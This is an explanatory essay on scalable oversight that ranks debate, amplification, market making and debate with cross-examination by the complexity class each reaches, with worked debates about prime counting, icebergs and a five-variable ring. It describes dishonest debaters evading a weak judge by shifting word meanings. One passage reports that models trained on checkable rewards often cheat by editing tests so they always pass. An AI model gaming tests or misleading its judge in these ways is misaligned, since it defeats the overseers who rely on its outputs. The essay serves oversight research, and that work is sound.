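# Ranking scalable oversight proposals by the complexity class they reach

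## What it means for an oversight method to reach a complexity class

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a limited judge can supervise AI systems on tasks the judge cannot assess alone. Training an AI model usually relies at some point on a person who demonstrates the task or scores the model's output. Once the answers become too long, too technical or too subtle for the person to check, the score measures only how good an answer looks, and a model trained on it learns to produce answers that look good. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debates between two models and models that help their own judge. To compare the proposals theoretically, some of these researchers use a method from theoretical computer science. They replace the human judge with an algorithm and work out which class of problems the trained models would then answer correctly.

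The practice began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI. The paper starts from tasks that people can do themselves, such as labelling an image, which a model can learn by copying them. It then considers tasks that people can't do but can still judge, such as a robot doing a backflip. In still harder cases, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to find. Another model could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, as might any reply to that objection. Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue about the answer in front of a human, who picks the winner, and called this game debate.

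Whether debate works with real people is an empirical question, but the dialogue models of 2018 were too weak to test it in ordinary language. For intuition, Irving and colleagues turned to an idealised version in which any polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, a program whose running time stays manageable as its input grows) can replace the human. This algorithm takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. The models have unlimited computing power. This assumption is very unrealistic, but it is useful for studying judges, because if a model can learn anything, any failure to learn must come from the training signal. They called the results "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to match them.

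### The classes

Complexity theory classifies problems, where a problem is an infinite family of questions, such as "Given any position on a board of any size, does White win?" A question about one particular chess position is not a problem in this sense, because it has one fixed answer, which a program could simply print. The theory measures a problem's difficulty by how fast the work grows as the question gets longer, taking the worst case at each length. It mostly deals with decision problems, whose answer is yes or no, but this restriction loses little. As Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) explain in *Complexity Theory*, a program that can answer "is there a route shorter than *k*?" can also find the length of the shortest route by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths.

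P contains the problems that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in *n*, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, where *n* is the length of the question. Whether two whole numbers share a common factor is a problem in P. Euclid's algorithm solves it by repeated division, and the number of divisions grows only in proportion to the number of digits. The work in trial division, the schoolbook method for finding a number's factors, grows with the number itself, which roughly doubles with each added binary digit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a 60-digit binary numeral can represent a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Computer scientists therefore treat P as a rough stand-in for what is feasible. Although $n^{99}$ is also a polynomial, Allender and colleagues note that most natural problems in P have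 algorithms that take about $n^4$ steps or fewer.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A program can check an assignment by substituting its values into the formula, but finding one that works may mean trying $2^n$ assignments for *n* variables. When no assignment works, no known method of proving this always gives a comparably short proof.

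PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, with no limit on time. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, which can be phrased as a decision problem by asking whether there are at least *k* primes below a given *n*-digit number. A program can go through the numbers one at a time, test each for primality, and keep a running count. It has to remember only a few *n*-digit numbers, though it runs for exponentially many steps. Go with a limit on the number of moves is also in PSPACE, because a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory for the next. Such games do not seem to be in NP, because a proof that Black can force a win would have to contain Black's reply to every possible move by White, which is far too much to write down.

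EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial *p*. One of them is whether a given program halts within *k* steps, with *k* in ordinary digits. The obvious method is to run the program for *k* steps and see, which takes time exponential in the number of digits of *k*. (If the question spelled out *k* in tally marks, the same method would be polynomial, simply because the question would be so much longer.)

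NEXP stands to EXP as NP stands to P. It contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a graph has a path that visits every vertex exactly once, when the graph is described by a small circuit. The circuit takes the numbers of two vertices and outputs whether an edge joins them, so a circuit that reads *n*-bit numbers can describe a graph with $2^n$ vertices. The natural proof is the path itself, which has exponentially many entries and is therefore too long for a polynomial-time judge to read.

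R and RE come from an older theory in which running time doesn't matter. R contains every problem that some program always decides, however long it takes. One example is whether a program of length *n* halts within $2^{2^{2^n}}$ steps, a problem that lies outside NEXP. Without the step limit, this becomes the halting problem, which is outside R but still in RE. RE contains every problem for which some program confirms every yes-answer but may never halt when the answer is no. For the halting problem, that program runs the given program and answers yes if it halts.

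The classes form a chain:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP} \subseteq \mathrm{NEXP} \subsetneq \mathrm{R} \subsetneq \mathrm{RE}$$

NP is contained in PSPACE because a program can try every proof in turn, reusing the same memory for each. PSPACE is contained in EXP because a machine with *s* bits of memory has only about $2^s$ configurations. If it repeats one, it will loop forever, so a machine that halts must do so in exponential time.

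The symbol $\subseteq$ allows the two classes to be equal, so a method ranked higher on the chain may not reach a larger class. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that faster programs cannot. This makes P strictly smaller than EXP, and a version of the theorem for NP-style classes makes NP strictly smaller than NEXP. At least one of the three steps from P up to EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. P $\neq$ NP, P $\neq$ PSPACE, PSPACE $\neq$ EXP, PSPACE $\neq$ NEXP and EXP $\neq$ NEXP are all conjectures. Most are widely believed, and some look very hard to prove. For example, if P equals NP then EXP equals NEXP, so a proof that EXP differs from NEXP would also prove that P differs from NP. Even Irving and colleagues describe the class of counting problems as strictly smaller than PSPACE, which is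 also unproved.

The ranking of oversight methods depends on conjectures that the complexity classes differ. For example, debate reaches PSPACE, while a model that merely copies its judge reaches P. If P and PSPACE turned out to be equal, debate would have no advantage over that model by this measure.

### Hubinger's definition

Irving and colleagues used the idea for one method. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, generalised it so that he could place many proposals on one scale and get a sense of how far beyond human ability each might go. He made three assumptions. The judge *H* can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. Training and the resulting models are as powerful as one likes. And *H* can query the model while training goes on. A proposal to train a model *M* on a loss function $L_M$ (a score that training tries to make as low as possible) then *accesses*,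 or reaches, a class *C* if

$$\forall\, l \in C \;\; \exists\, H \;\; \forall\, M \in \mathrm{Opt}(L_M, H) \;\; \forall x : \quad M(x) = [x \in l].$$

Here *l* is a decision problem, treated as the set of questions whose answer is yes, and $\mathrm{Opt}(L_M, H)$ is the set of models that reach the lowest possible loss when the judge follows strategy *H*. The definition requires that, for every problem in the class, the judge has a polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model answers every question correctly. When the method is a game between two models, "optimal" means that neither could improve its score by playing differently.

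In the order of the quantifiers, *H* comes after *l*, so the analyst may tailor the judge to the problem, much as one might write separate rulebooks for judging chemistry questions and tax questions. But *H* comes before *x*, so the rulebook cannot contain the answer to the particular question being judged. The condition also covers *every* optimal model. If a judge gives all answers the same score, a model that always lies is as optimal as one that always tells the truth, and the method has achieved nothing.

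Hubinger treats the model under training as an oracle that the judge can query. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult, and each reply counts as one step, however hard the question was. Hubinger's oracle differs in that its replies are whatever the model outputs, right or wrong. A judge who wants to know how many primes lie below a large number could ask the model for the counts in the lower and upper halves of the range, then add them. The queries and the addition count as the judge's work, but the computation behind the replies does not. If it did, a judge who consulted an exponential-time model would no longer be a polynomial-time judge, and Hubinger's proofs for several methods would fail.

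Four things are easy to confuse: what the judge can compute, what the judge can verify, what the model computes and what the judge may trust. Suppose the question is whether Black can force a win from some position in move-limited Go. The judge can compute whether a move is legal and who has the higher score at the end, and tasks like these are in P. Without help, the judge can also verify any yes-answer that comes with a short checkable proof. Problems with such proofs are in NP, but forced wins in Go are not known to have them. The model may compute anything, and here it may have to search through exponentially many games. The judge may trust the model's answer on any problem in the class that the method reaches, provided that the model is optimal.

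"Debate reaches PSPACE" refers only to this last, conditional kind of trust. The definition doesn't require anyone to solve PSPACE problems in polynomial time, or the judge to be able to confirm any answer afterward. Hubinger likewise says the guarantee is that the answer is correct at the optimum, not that a human can verify it. If one drops the assumption of optimal play and counts only what a polynomial-time judge can verify directly, debate reaches only NP. The judge's confidence in the answer therefore depends on confidence that training found an optimum, which the definition does not establish. Several researchers have doubted that real training ever finds one.

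### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the list of placements

A proof that a method reaches a class is a lower bound. It gives a judge strategy that works for every problem in the class, but a better strategy might solve more. An upper bound is a proof that no judge strategy takes the method outside some class. Copying a polynomial-time judge has an obvious upper bound, since a perfect copy solves only what the judge solves. Debate's upper bound is PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can search the whole tree of possible debates, and this matches its lower bound. Most other published placements are only lower bounds, and Hubinger presented all of his that way.

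Lower bounds can move without any change in the method. Recursive reward modelling, in which models trained earlier help a human evaluate the next one, was first proved to reach NP. Hubinger raised that to PSPACE in his first list of 2020, and placed two forms of amplification in the same class. Amplification trains a model to imitate or satisfy a human who may consult that same model. Soon afterwards, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (July 2020), he moved all three methods to EXP because he had become convinced that his proof for a different method also applied to them. HCH is the ideal limit of amplification, a human consulting copies of the same human, who can consult further copies in turn. In weak HCH the copies exchange only short text. Strong HCH also lets them pass pointers, short names for objects too large to read, which the judge can open one piece at a time.

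Proving that one method outranks another requires a lower bound for the stronger method, an upper bound for the weaker one, and a proof that the two classes differ. Few pairs of methods have all three. Market making, which trains one model to predict where the judge's opinion will end up, provably outranks copying the judge, because EXP is strictly larger than P. It outranks debate only if EXP is larger than PSPACE, which is conjectured but not proved. Hubinger's list places debate with cross-examination, in which one debater can question copies of the other, at NEXP, above weak amplification at EXP. But both entries are lower bounds, so the list alone would not establish that order even if someone proved that NEXP and EXP differ.

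The table gives Hubinger's revised placements, plus the one Irving and colleagues assign to direct judging. "Exact" marks a method with a matching upper bound.

| Method | How it works | Class | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies the judge's own answers | P | Exact |
| Direct judging | The model offers an answer with evidence, and the judge scores it | NP | Exact |
| Debate | Two models argue against each other, and the judge picks the winner | PSPACE | Exact |
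| Imitative amplification (weak HCH) | The model imitates a human who consults that same model in short messages | EXP | Lower |
| Approval-based amplification | A human who consults the model scores its answers | EXP | Lower |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward model learns the verdicts of a human with AI help, then trains the next model | EXP | Lower |
| Market making | One model predicts the judge's final belief; another offers arguments that would change the prediction | EXP | Lower |
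| Debate with cross-examination | A debater may question copies of its opponent that have not seen the later debate | NEXP | Lower |
| Imitative amplification (strong HCH) | Amplification in which messages may contain pointers | R | Lower |
| Market making with pointers | Market making in which arguments and predictions may contain pointers | R | Lower |

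## Direct supervision and debate: from P and NP to PSPACE

The 2018 paper places imitation learning at P, direct judging at NP and debate at PSPACE in a single hierarchy. The judge *H* is the same polynomial-time program at every level, and the levels differ in how many statements the models may make before *H* gives its verdict.

At the lowest level, the models make no statements. *H* answers the question *q* by itself, and a model is trained to fit those answers. Irving and colleagues match this to supervised learning. A large enough model can copy any program that answers this way, but it can't do better than the answers it was trained on, except by smoothing out random errors.

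Now let the model make one statement *x*, and reward it if the judge accepts. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number has a factor between 2 and some limit *k*. The judge may have no idea how to find one, but if the model names a factor, the judge can do the division. A model with unlimited computing power will find a factor whenever one exists, so at the optimum it earns the reward exactly when

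$$\exists x: \; H(q,x) = 1.$$

The problems of this form are the problems in NP. Irving and colleagues match this rung to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from its score. A yes is more secure than a no because it comes with a factor that anyone can check. A no means only that the model failed to produce a factor, and the judge can rely on it only by assuming that the model would have found one if it existed.

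Much current training resembles this rung. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count rewards that a program can verify among the main drivers of recent progress. Their examples are numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs, and code that must pass tests. They also warn that if the set-up is even slightly wrong, models often find a way to cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass.

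For many questions, no single statement would settle the matter. Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on holiday. If a model answers "Alaska", a person can't tell whether somewhere else would be better without going through all the other destinations. A second model, rewarded for beating the first, can supply the one comparison that matters. It says "Bali", the person prefers Bali, and Alaska loses. If the person can rank any two destinations, the first model is safe only if it names the best one. In symbols, the judge's verdict now tracks

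$$\exists x \; \forall y: \; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

which here means that some destination *x* holds up against every alternative *y*. A debate with a fixed number *n* of alternating statements reaches the class $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$, and these classes together make up the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE.

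In the full game, both models see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements until the judge decides. In the holiday debate, one model might object that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the other might reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither model lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, and a model loses if it abandons its argument for a new one, such as by proposing Hawaii instead.

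### Why debate reaches PSPACE

According to the theorem in the 2018 paper, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof uses quantified formulas, which are logical formulas where each variable is 0 or 1 and is governed by "there exists" or "for all". One can read such a formula as a game between Alice, who argues that it is true, and Bob, who argues that it is false. Alice picks the values of the "there exists" variables and Bob picks the values of the "for all" variables, in the order the variables appear. The judge then substitutes the values and works out whether the result is true, which takes only polynomial time.

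In the formula "there exists *x* such that for all *y*, *x* = *y*", Alice has to choose first and Bob chooses the opposite value, so Alice loses and the formula is false. In "for all *y* there exists *x* such that *x* = *y*", Bob chooses first and Alice copies him, so Alice wins and the formula is true.

The same holds for longer formulas, which we can show by working backward from the last move. If the last move is Alice's, she can win exactly when some value makes the remaining formula true, which is what "there exists" means. If it is Bob's, she is guaranteed to win exactly when every value makes the formula true, which is what "for all" means. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so Alice has a winning strategy if the whole formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

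The remaining step is to show that every PSPACE problem can take this form, for which Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches an argument that also constructs the debate.

Suppose a program decides the problem using a polynomial amount of memory. A snapshot of the program records its memory and its place in the instructions, so it is short enough to write down. The run may be exponentially long, say $2^m$ steps, but *m* is only polynomial in the length of the question. (We assume that a program that finishes early clears its memory and idles.) Alice claims that the run leads from the starting snapshot to the accepting one. She must support this by writing down the snapshot halfway through. Bob then picks the half of the run that he says is wrong, and Alice writes down the snapshot at the midpoint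 of that half. After *m* rounds, two snapshots remain that are supposedly one step apart, and the judge can check this by running that step.

As a formula, let $R_k(A,B)$ mean that the program gets from snapshot *A* to snapshot *B* in $2^k$ steps. Then

$$R_k(A,B) \iff \exists M \;\; \forall (C,D) \in \{(A,M),(M,B)\}: \; R_{k-1}(C,D).$$

Alice chooses the midpoint *M*, and Bob then chooses one of the two halves. If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and Bob will have only true claims to choose from. If her claim is false, no midpoint can make both halves true, so Bob can always choose a false one. He does this *m* times, and the judge then catches the false step.

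Bob's choice also keeps the formula short. Writing out both halves would double its length at every level, making it exponentially long. With "for all", one copy of the shorter claim covers both halves. The debate stays short too, because the judge looks only at the halves Bob picks. For example, a program with 100 bits of memory could pass through about $10^{30}$ memory states, but roughly 100 halvings would be enough to settle a dispute about its run.

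The underlying mathematics is much older than the proposal to train AI with it. According to Li and colleagues, the idea of players with unlimited computing power convincing a polynomial-time judge was already present in work on "alternating" machines by Chandra and colleagues in 1981. (A single player can also reach PSPACE if the judge may toss coins, but the proof is of a different kind.)

### Why it stops there

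A cleverer judge can't take this form of debate beyond PSPACE, because a backtracking search can solve any such game with about as much memory as the transcript takes up. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give this reason in a footnote to *Writeup* (2020), an account of later work on debate at OpenAI.

The search plays one debate to the end, runs *H* to see who won, then goes back one statement and tries the next alternative. If Alice speaks next, the position is a win for her as soon as one of her options leads to a win, but if Bob speaks next, it is a win for her only if all his options fail. The search tries options in alphabetical order, so the current transcript shows which ones it has already covered and no separate record is needed. The transcript can't be longer than the polynomial-time judge can read, so the search uses only polynomial memory, which matches the theorem's bound.

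### Counting the primes below 1,024

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes lie below a given number. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. The judge asks her how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Bob points to the half whose count he disputes, and Alice has to split that count in the same way. Here is one way the debate could go.

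| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split (lower + upper) | True counts of the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1023 | 173 | 97 + 76 | 97, 75 | 512–1023 |
| 2 | 512–1023 | 76 | 38 + 38 | 38, 37 | 768–1023 |
| 3 | 768–1023 | 38 | 19 + 19 | 19, 18 | 896–1023 |
| 4 | 896–1023 | 19 | 8 + 11 | 8, 10 | 960–1023 |
| 5 | 960–1023 | 11 | 5 + 6 | 5, 5 | 992–1023 |
| 6 | 992–1023 | 6 | 2 + 4 | 1, 4 | 992–1007 |
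| 7 | 992–1007 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1, 0 | 1000–1007 |
| 8 | 1000–1007 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0, 0 | 1000–1003 |
| 9 | 1000–1003 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0, 0 | 1000–1001 |
| 10 | 1000–1001 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0, 0 | 1001 |

Alice ends up claiming that 1,001 is prime. The judge tests the claim, finds that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge never sees the true counts in the fifth column. The judge only checks that each of Alice's splits adds up to the number she gave before, then tests one number for primality. Bob needs the true counts, and in the theorem he has the computing power to find them.

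Putting the extra prime somewhere else, or making several errors that partly cancel, would not have helped Alice. Two correct halves add up to a correct total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to dispute. If she had said 172 and given true counts throughout, Bob could have disputed any half and would always have ended at a number she was right about. Alice can be sure of winning only if she gives the true count at the start.

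With a limit of 1,024, the judge could test every number. Debate becomes useful as the limit grows, because each doubling adds only one round. Counting the primes below $2^{1000}$ takes 1,000 rounds of debate, whereas the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly $2^{500}$ steps.

### How little the judge has to read

Irving and colleagues noticed that a judge doesn't need to take in the whole debate. An amateur can decide a game of Go between two professionals by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score, without understanding the strategy. The PSPACE result still holds for a judge who can look at only a few consecutive statements at a time, provided each has polynomial length. But Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would make more mistakes this way.

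Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how much the judge must read. In their protocol, after the debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation as a series of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob then names a gate he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's choice and that gate's two inputs and output. For a calculation with *m* gates, the judge reads $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, so a judge whose verdict takes a million gates would read about 23 bits.

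Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems debate can settle with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. They also show that the judge must read at least about $\log n$ bits when the answer depends on every bit of the question. These results still assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They leave open whether debates between actual language models would save the judge as much work.

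### What Irving and colleagues concluded

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues used the analogies with complexity classes to show that supervision need not be the limiting factor. If a weak judge can in principle reward correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, then a system is limited by the capacity of the models and people's skill at training them. Irving and colleagues therefore hoped that debate could align AI systems without making them weaker than systems trained with no safety measures. They did not treat the theorem as evidence that debate works with people, and their only experiment was a small image game with a trained classifier as the judge.

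This hope rests on what they call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The claim is true in the formal game because each split that supports a false total contains a false half, and Bob only has to point to it. With human judges it may fail, for instance because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues took the theorem to suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate in practice, but they did not claim that people are above that threshold.

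They also pointed out where the formal argument may not carry over. Halving works for counting primes because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. When a conclusion rests on several lines of evidence, one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary, but it isn't clear that this leads to the right answer if the parts don't combine so simply.

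Simulations with random events are another difficulty. If each step includes some noise, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, and halving would never find a bad step. The theorem still holds, because including the random numbers in the question makes the simulation deterministic. But Irving and colleagues thought real models probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, and they left open the search for a more natural one.

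### The comparison with amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they expected the two methods to have similar power. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, such as how many primes are in each half of a range, and combines the model's answers. The model then trains on the combined answer.

They expected debate and amplification to have similar power because PSPACE has two equivalent descriptions. It is the class of problems expressible as adversarial games of polynomial length, which fits debate, and also the class solvable by recursion of polynomial depth, which fits amplification. Recursion of polynomial depth stays within PSPACE because a program can work through the tree of subquestions one branch at a time, so it needs memory for only one branch. In the other direction, a program can evaluate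 a quantified formula recursively by setting the first variable to 0, then to 1, and combining the two results.

They called the equivalence "far from exact". In debate the training signal is the outcome of a whole game, while in amplification each step has its own signal. They also thought debate had an advantage when good subquestions are hard to find. In amplification, a human or a model imitating one has to think of the question that would expose a mistake, whereas in debate the opposing model is rewarded for finding it.

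Debates can also be shallower than amplification. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate finds the best of a thousand in two moves, whereas amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons. Irving and colleagues thought that amplification could close this gap by training the model that asks the subquestions to find mistakes in the answers. They argued that both methods reach PSPACE, assuming recursion of polynomial depth, but *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later raised the lower bound for amplification to EXP.

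## Debate with cross-examination: NEXP

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one correct and one clearly worse, and a judge who did not understand the problem tried to pick the correct one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The researchers wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong but that debaters can answer confidently without much mathematics.

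At first the debaters took turns writing free text. These debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could steer the debate away from the weak point in their argument by pretending not to understand a question or by replying with a new one. Barnes and colleagues therefore aimed to develop rules that would let judges identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They did not report reaching this target.

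The next version of the debates had a recursive structure, much like the prime-counting debate. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round. This made it harder for dishonest debaters to change the subject, but they found they could change the meaning of their words instead.

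In one debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases. The debater concluded that water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill, because the air no longer takes up room below the waterline. An increase for the ice and air together would imply a spill, but there is no such increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The opponent could try to explain the switch to the judge, but each side had only 250 characters for its argument, and the explanation often failed.

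Counting primes in ordinary words has the same weakness. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater could claim there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Both parts sound true, but the second is true only if "between" includes 5, in which case 5 is counted twice.

One clarifying question would settle the meaning of "between", but a debate about unfamiliar physics may involve concepts with more possible meanings than the debaters have room to rule out. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters also say ambiguous things.

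### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues found the same problem in the formal version of debate. The halving debate works for PSPACE because Alice can write down each snapshot in full. If the program uses an exponential amount of memory, a snapshot is too long to write down, so she has to describe it instead.

There are only $2^{1000}$ possible 1,000-bit descriptions, but a memory of $2^{1000}$ bits has $2^{2^{1000}}$ possible snapshots. Some descriptions must therefore fit an enormous number of snapshots.

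At the start of the debate, this does little harm. Both ends of the run are fixed, so one midpoint follows from the beginning and one leads to the end Alice claims. (This assumes the program can also run backward, which programmers can arrange.) If her claim is false, the two midpoints differ in at least one bit. Bob asks her for that bit, then disputes whichever half of the run her answer makes false.

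After another halving, Alice may have only vague descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Many readings of the middle fit some reading of the beginning, and many others fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Whichever half Bob disputes, Alice can defend it with a reading that makes it true. Each of Bob's questions settles only a small part of an exponentially large snapshot, so he can't find the false half with polynomially many questions.

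### The cross-examination rule

The remedy is to let a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. If the debaters are AI models, it works as follows.

1. Alice writes a claim, and the people running the debate save a copy of her as she was at that moment.
2. The debate continues, and Bob sees how Alice uses the claim.
3. Bob writes a question of up to 200 characters about the claim. The saved copy, which has seen nothing that came after the claim, answers in up to 200 characters.
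4. Bob may put the same question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. Bob quotes the question and answer in place of an argument, and the transcript identifies whose copy gave the answer.

The judge reads only what Bob quotes, so the questioning takes almost none of the judge's time. On AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Elizabeth Barnes explained that under this rule a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. She credited the idea to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

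In the iceberg debate, Bob can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy must answer before he reveals which step he will attack. If it answers that the phrase covers only the ice, he attacks the inference that water spills over, and if it includes the air, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he quotes the contradiction. If they avoid a clear answer, he rephrases the question and, if necessary, quotes the evasion. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

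Two substitutes have been proposed for debates between humans, since nobody can save a copy of a person. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer takes the debate back to the earlier round, the opponent commits to an answer there, and they replay from that point. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

The other substitute uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a reader replying to them found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team whose chances of winning have fallen below half should issue a challenge whether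 or not anyone has cheated. Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no accuracy figures.

### How the rule reaches NEXP

Suppose Bob asks saved copies of Alice, "What was bit *i* of the memory after step *j*?" for various *i* and *j*. Each copy sees only one question and none of the later debate, so its answer can depend only on *i* and *j*. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers form a table with one entry for each pair. For a run of $2^n$ steps with $2^n$ bits of memory, the table has $2^{2n}$ entries. Nobody writes it down, but Bob can ask about any entry, so Alice has in effect committed to all of them.

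Bob can now use the halving argument again, because the table fixes the exact snapshot behind each vague description. The debate ends at a single step of the program, which involves only a few bits. If Alice's values for those bits match the table, the judge sees a step that breaks the program's rules. If they don't, Bob quotes a copy that contradicts her.

This takes debate from PSPACE to EXP. In a NEXP problem, a yes-answer has a proof that may be exponentially long, so Alice's copies must commit to the proof as well. A standard example is Succinct-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which a small circuit describes a very large formula. Given the number of a clause (one of the conditions that make up the formula), the circuit outputs the clause's three variables and whether each is negated. A circuit that reads *n*-bit numbers can describe $2^n$ clauses. The problem is to decide whether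 any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Every problem in NEXP can be translated into this form. The variables represent the bits of the proof and of a complete record of the program checking it. Each bit of the record depends on only a few others, and the same rule applies throughout, so a small circuit can list all the conditions.

Alice says the formula is satisfiable, and Bob says it is not. Bob names a clause, and the judge runs the circuit to find its three variables. Bob asks a separate copy of Alice, saved at the start, for the value of each variable. If the three values make the clause true, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

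If the formula is satisfiable, Alice can win by having every copy answer from the same satisfying assignment. If it is not, any assignment her copies use violates some clause, and Bob can win by naming that clause. The judge reads only a clause number and three bits, even if the assignment has $2^n$ entries.

### Five variables in a ring

Suppose, for example, that five variables, $x_0$ to $x_4$, are arranged in a ring, and each must differ from the next. (In a formula, "these two differ" becomes two clauses, one requiring at least one of them to be true and one requiring at least one to be false.) These constraints can't all be satisfied, because the values would have to alternate between 0 and 1 around a ring with an odd number of places. Suppose Alice claims that the constraints can be satisfied, and her copies answer 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

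| Condition | Values from Alice's copies | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0 \neq x_1$ | 0, 1 | Yes |
| $x_1 \neq x_2$ | 1, 0 | Yes |
| $x_2 \neq x_3$ | 0, 1 | Yes |
| $x_3 \neq x_4$ | 1, 0 | Yes |
| $x_4 \neq x_0$ | 0, 0 | No |

Bob names the last condition, and the judge sees two zeros. If Alice herself answered after hearing Bob name that condition, she could reply that $x_4$ is 0 and $x_0$ is 1. She could do the same for any of the five conditions, because each can be met on its own. A saved copy asked for $x_0$ gets no information about whether Bob will compare that value with $x_1$ or $x_4$. The same debate works for a ring of $2^{1000}+1$ variables, where each variable's name takes about 1,000 bits.

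Alice might have her copies answer at random, so Bob can ask ten copies for the value of each variable in a clause, and win if any two disagree about the same variable. Setting each variable to the value the copies are more likely to give produces an assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment violates some clause, and Bob names that clause. Alice can win only if all ten copies give the less likely value for at least one of the clause's three variables. The chance of this is at most $1/2^{10}$ for each variable, so her chance of winning is at most 3 in 1,024.

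Repeated questions don't hurt an honest Alice in this game, since her copies always agree, but honest people may be less consistent. A reader replying to Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a debater could ask a question so obscure that an honest opponent and their partner would probably answer it differently.

### Whether the class stops at NEXP

Barnes and colleagues work through the case of a program's run in their writeup and link to a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*, for the general proof. One reader found that document hard to parse and asked for the theorem in textbook terms. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit Barnes and Christiano with extending debate "to all of NEXP". This result gives only a lower bound on what debate with cross-examination can decide.

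Debate with cross-examination can probably go beyond NEXP. If Alice and Bob swap their claims, the same debate decides whether the formula is unsatisfiable. The method therefore also reaches coNEXP, the class of problems whose no-answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. Complexity theorists generally expect coNEXP to contain problems outside NEXP.

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied similar games in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*. In these games, two players with unlimited computing power argue before a polynomial-time referee. The players may have imperfect information, or imperfect recall, meaning that they forget things they once knew. A debater whose saved copies answer separately is much like a player with imperfect recall. The paper used such games to characterise both NEXP and coNEXP, but gave only partial results for other exponential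 classes.

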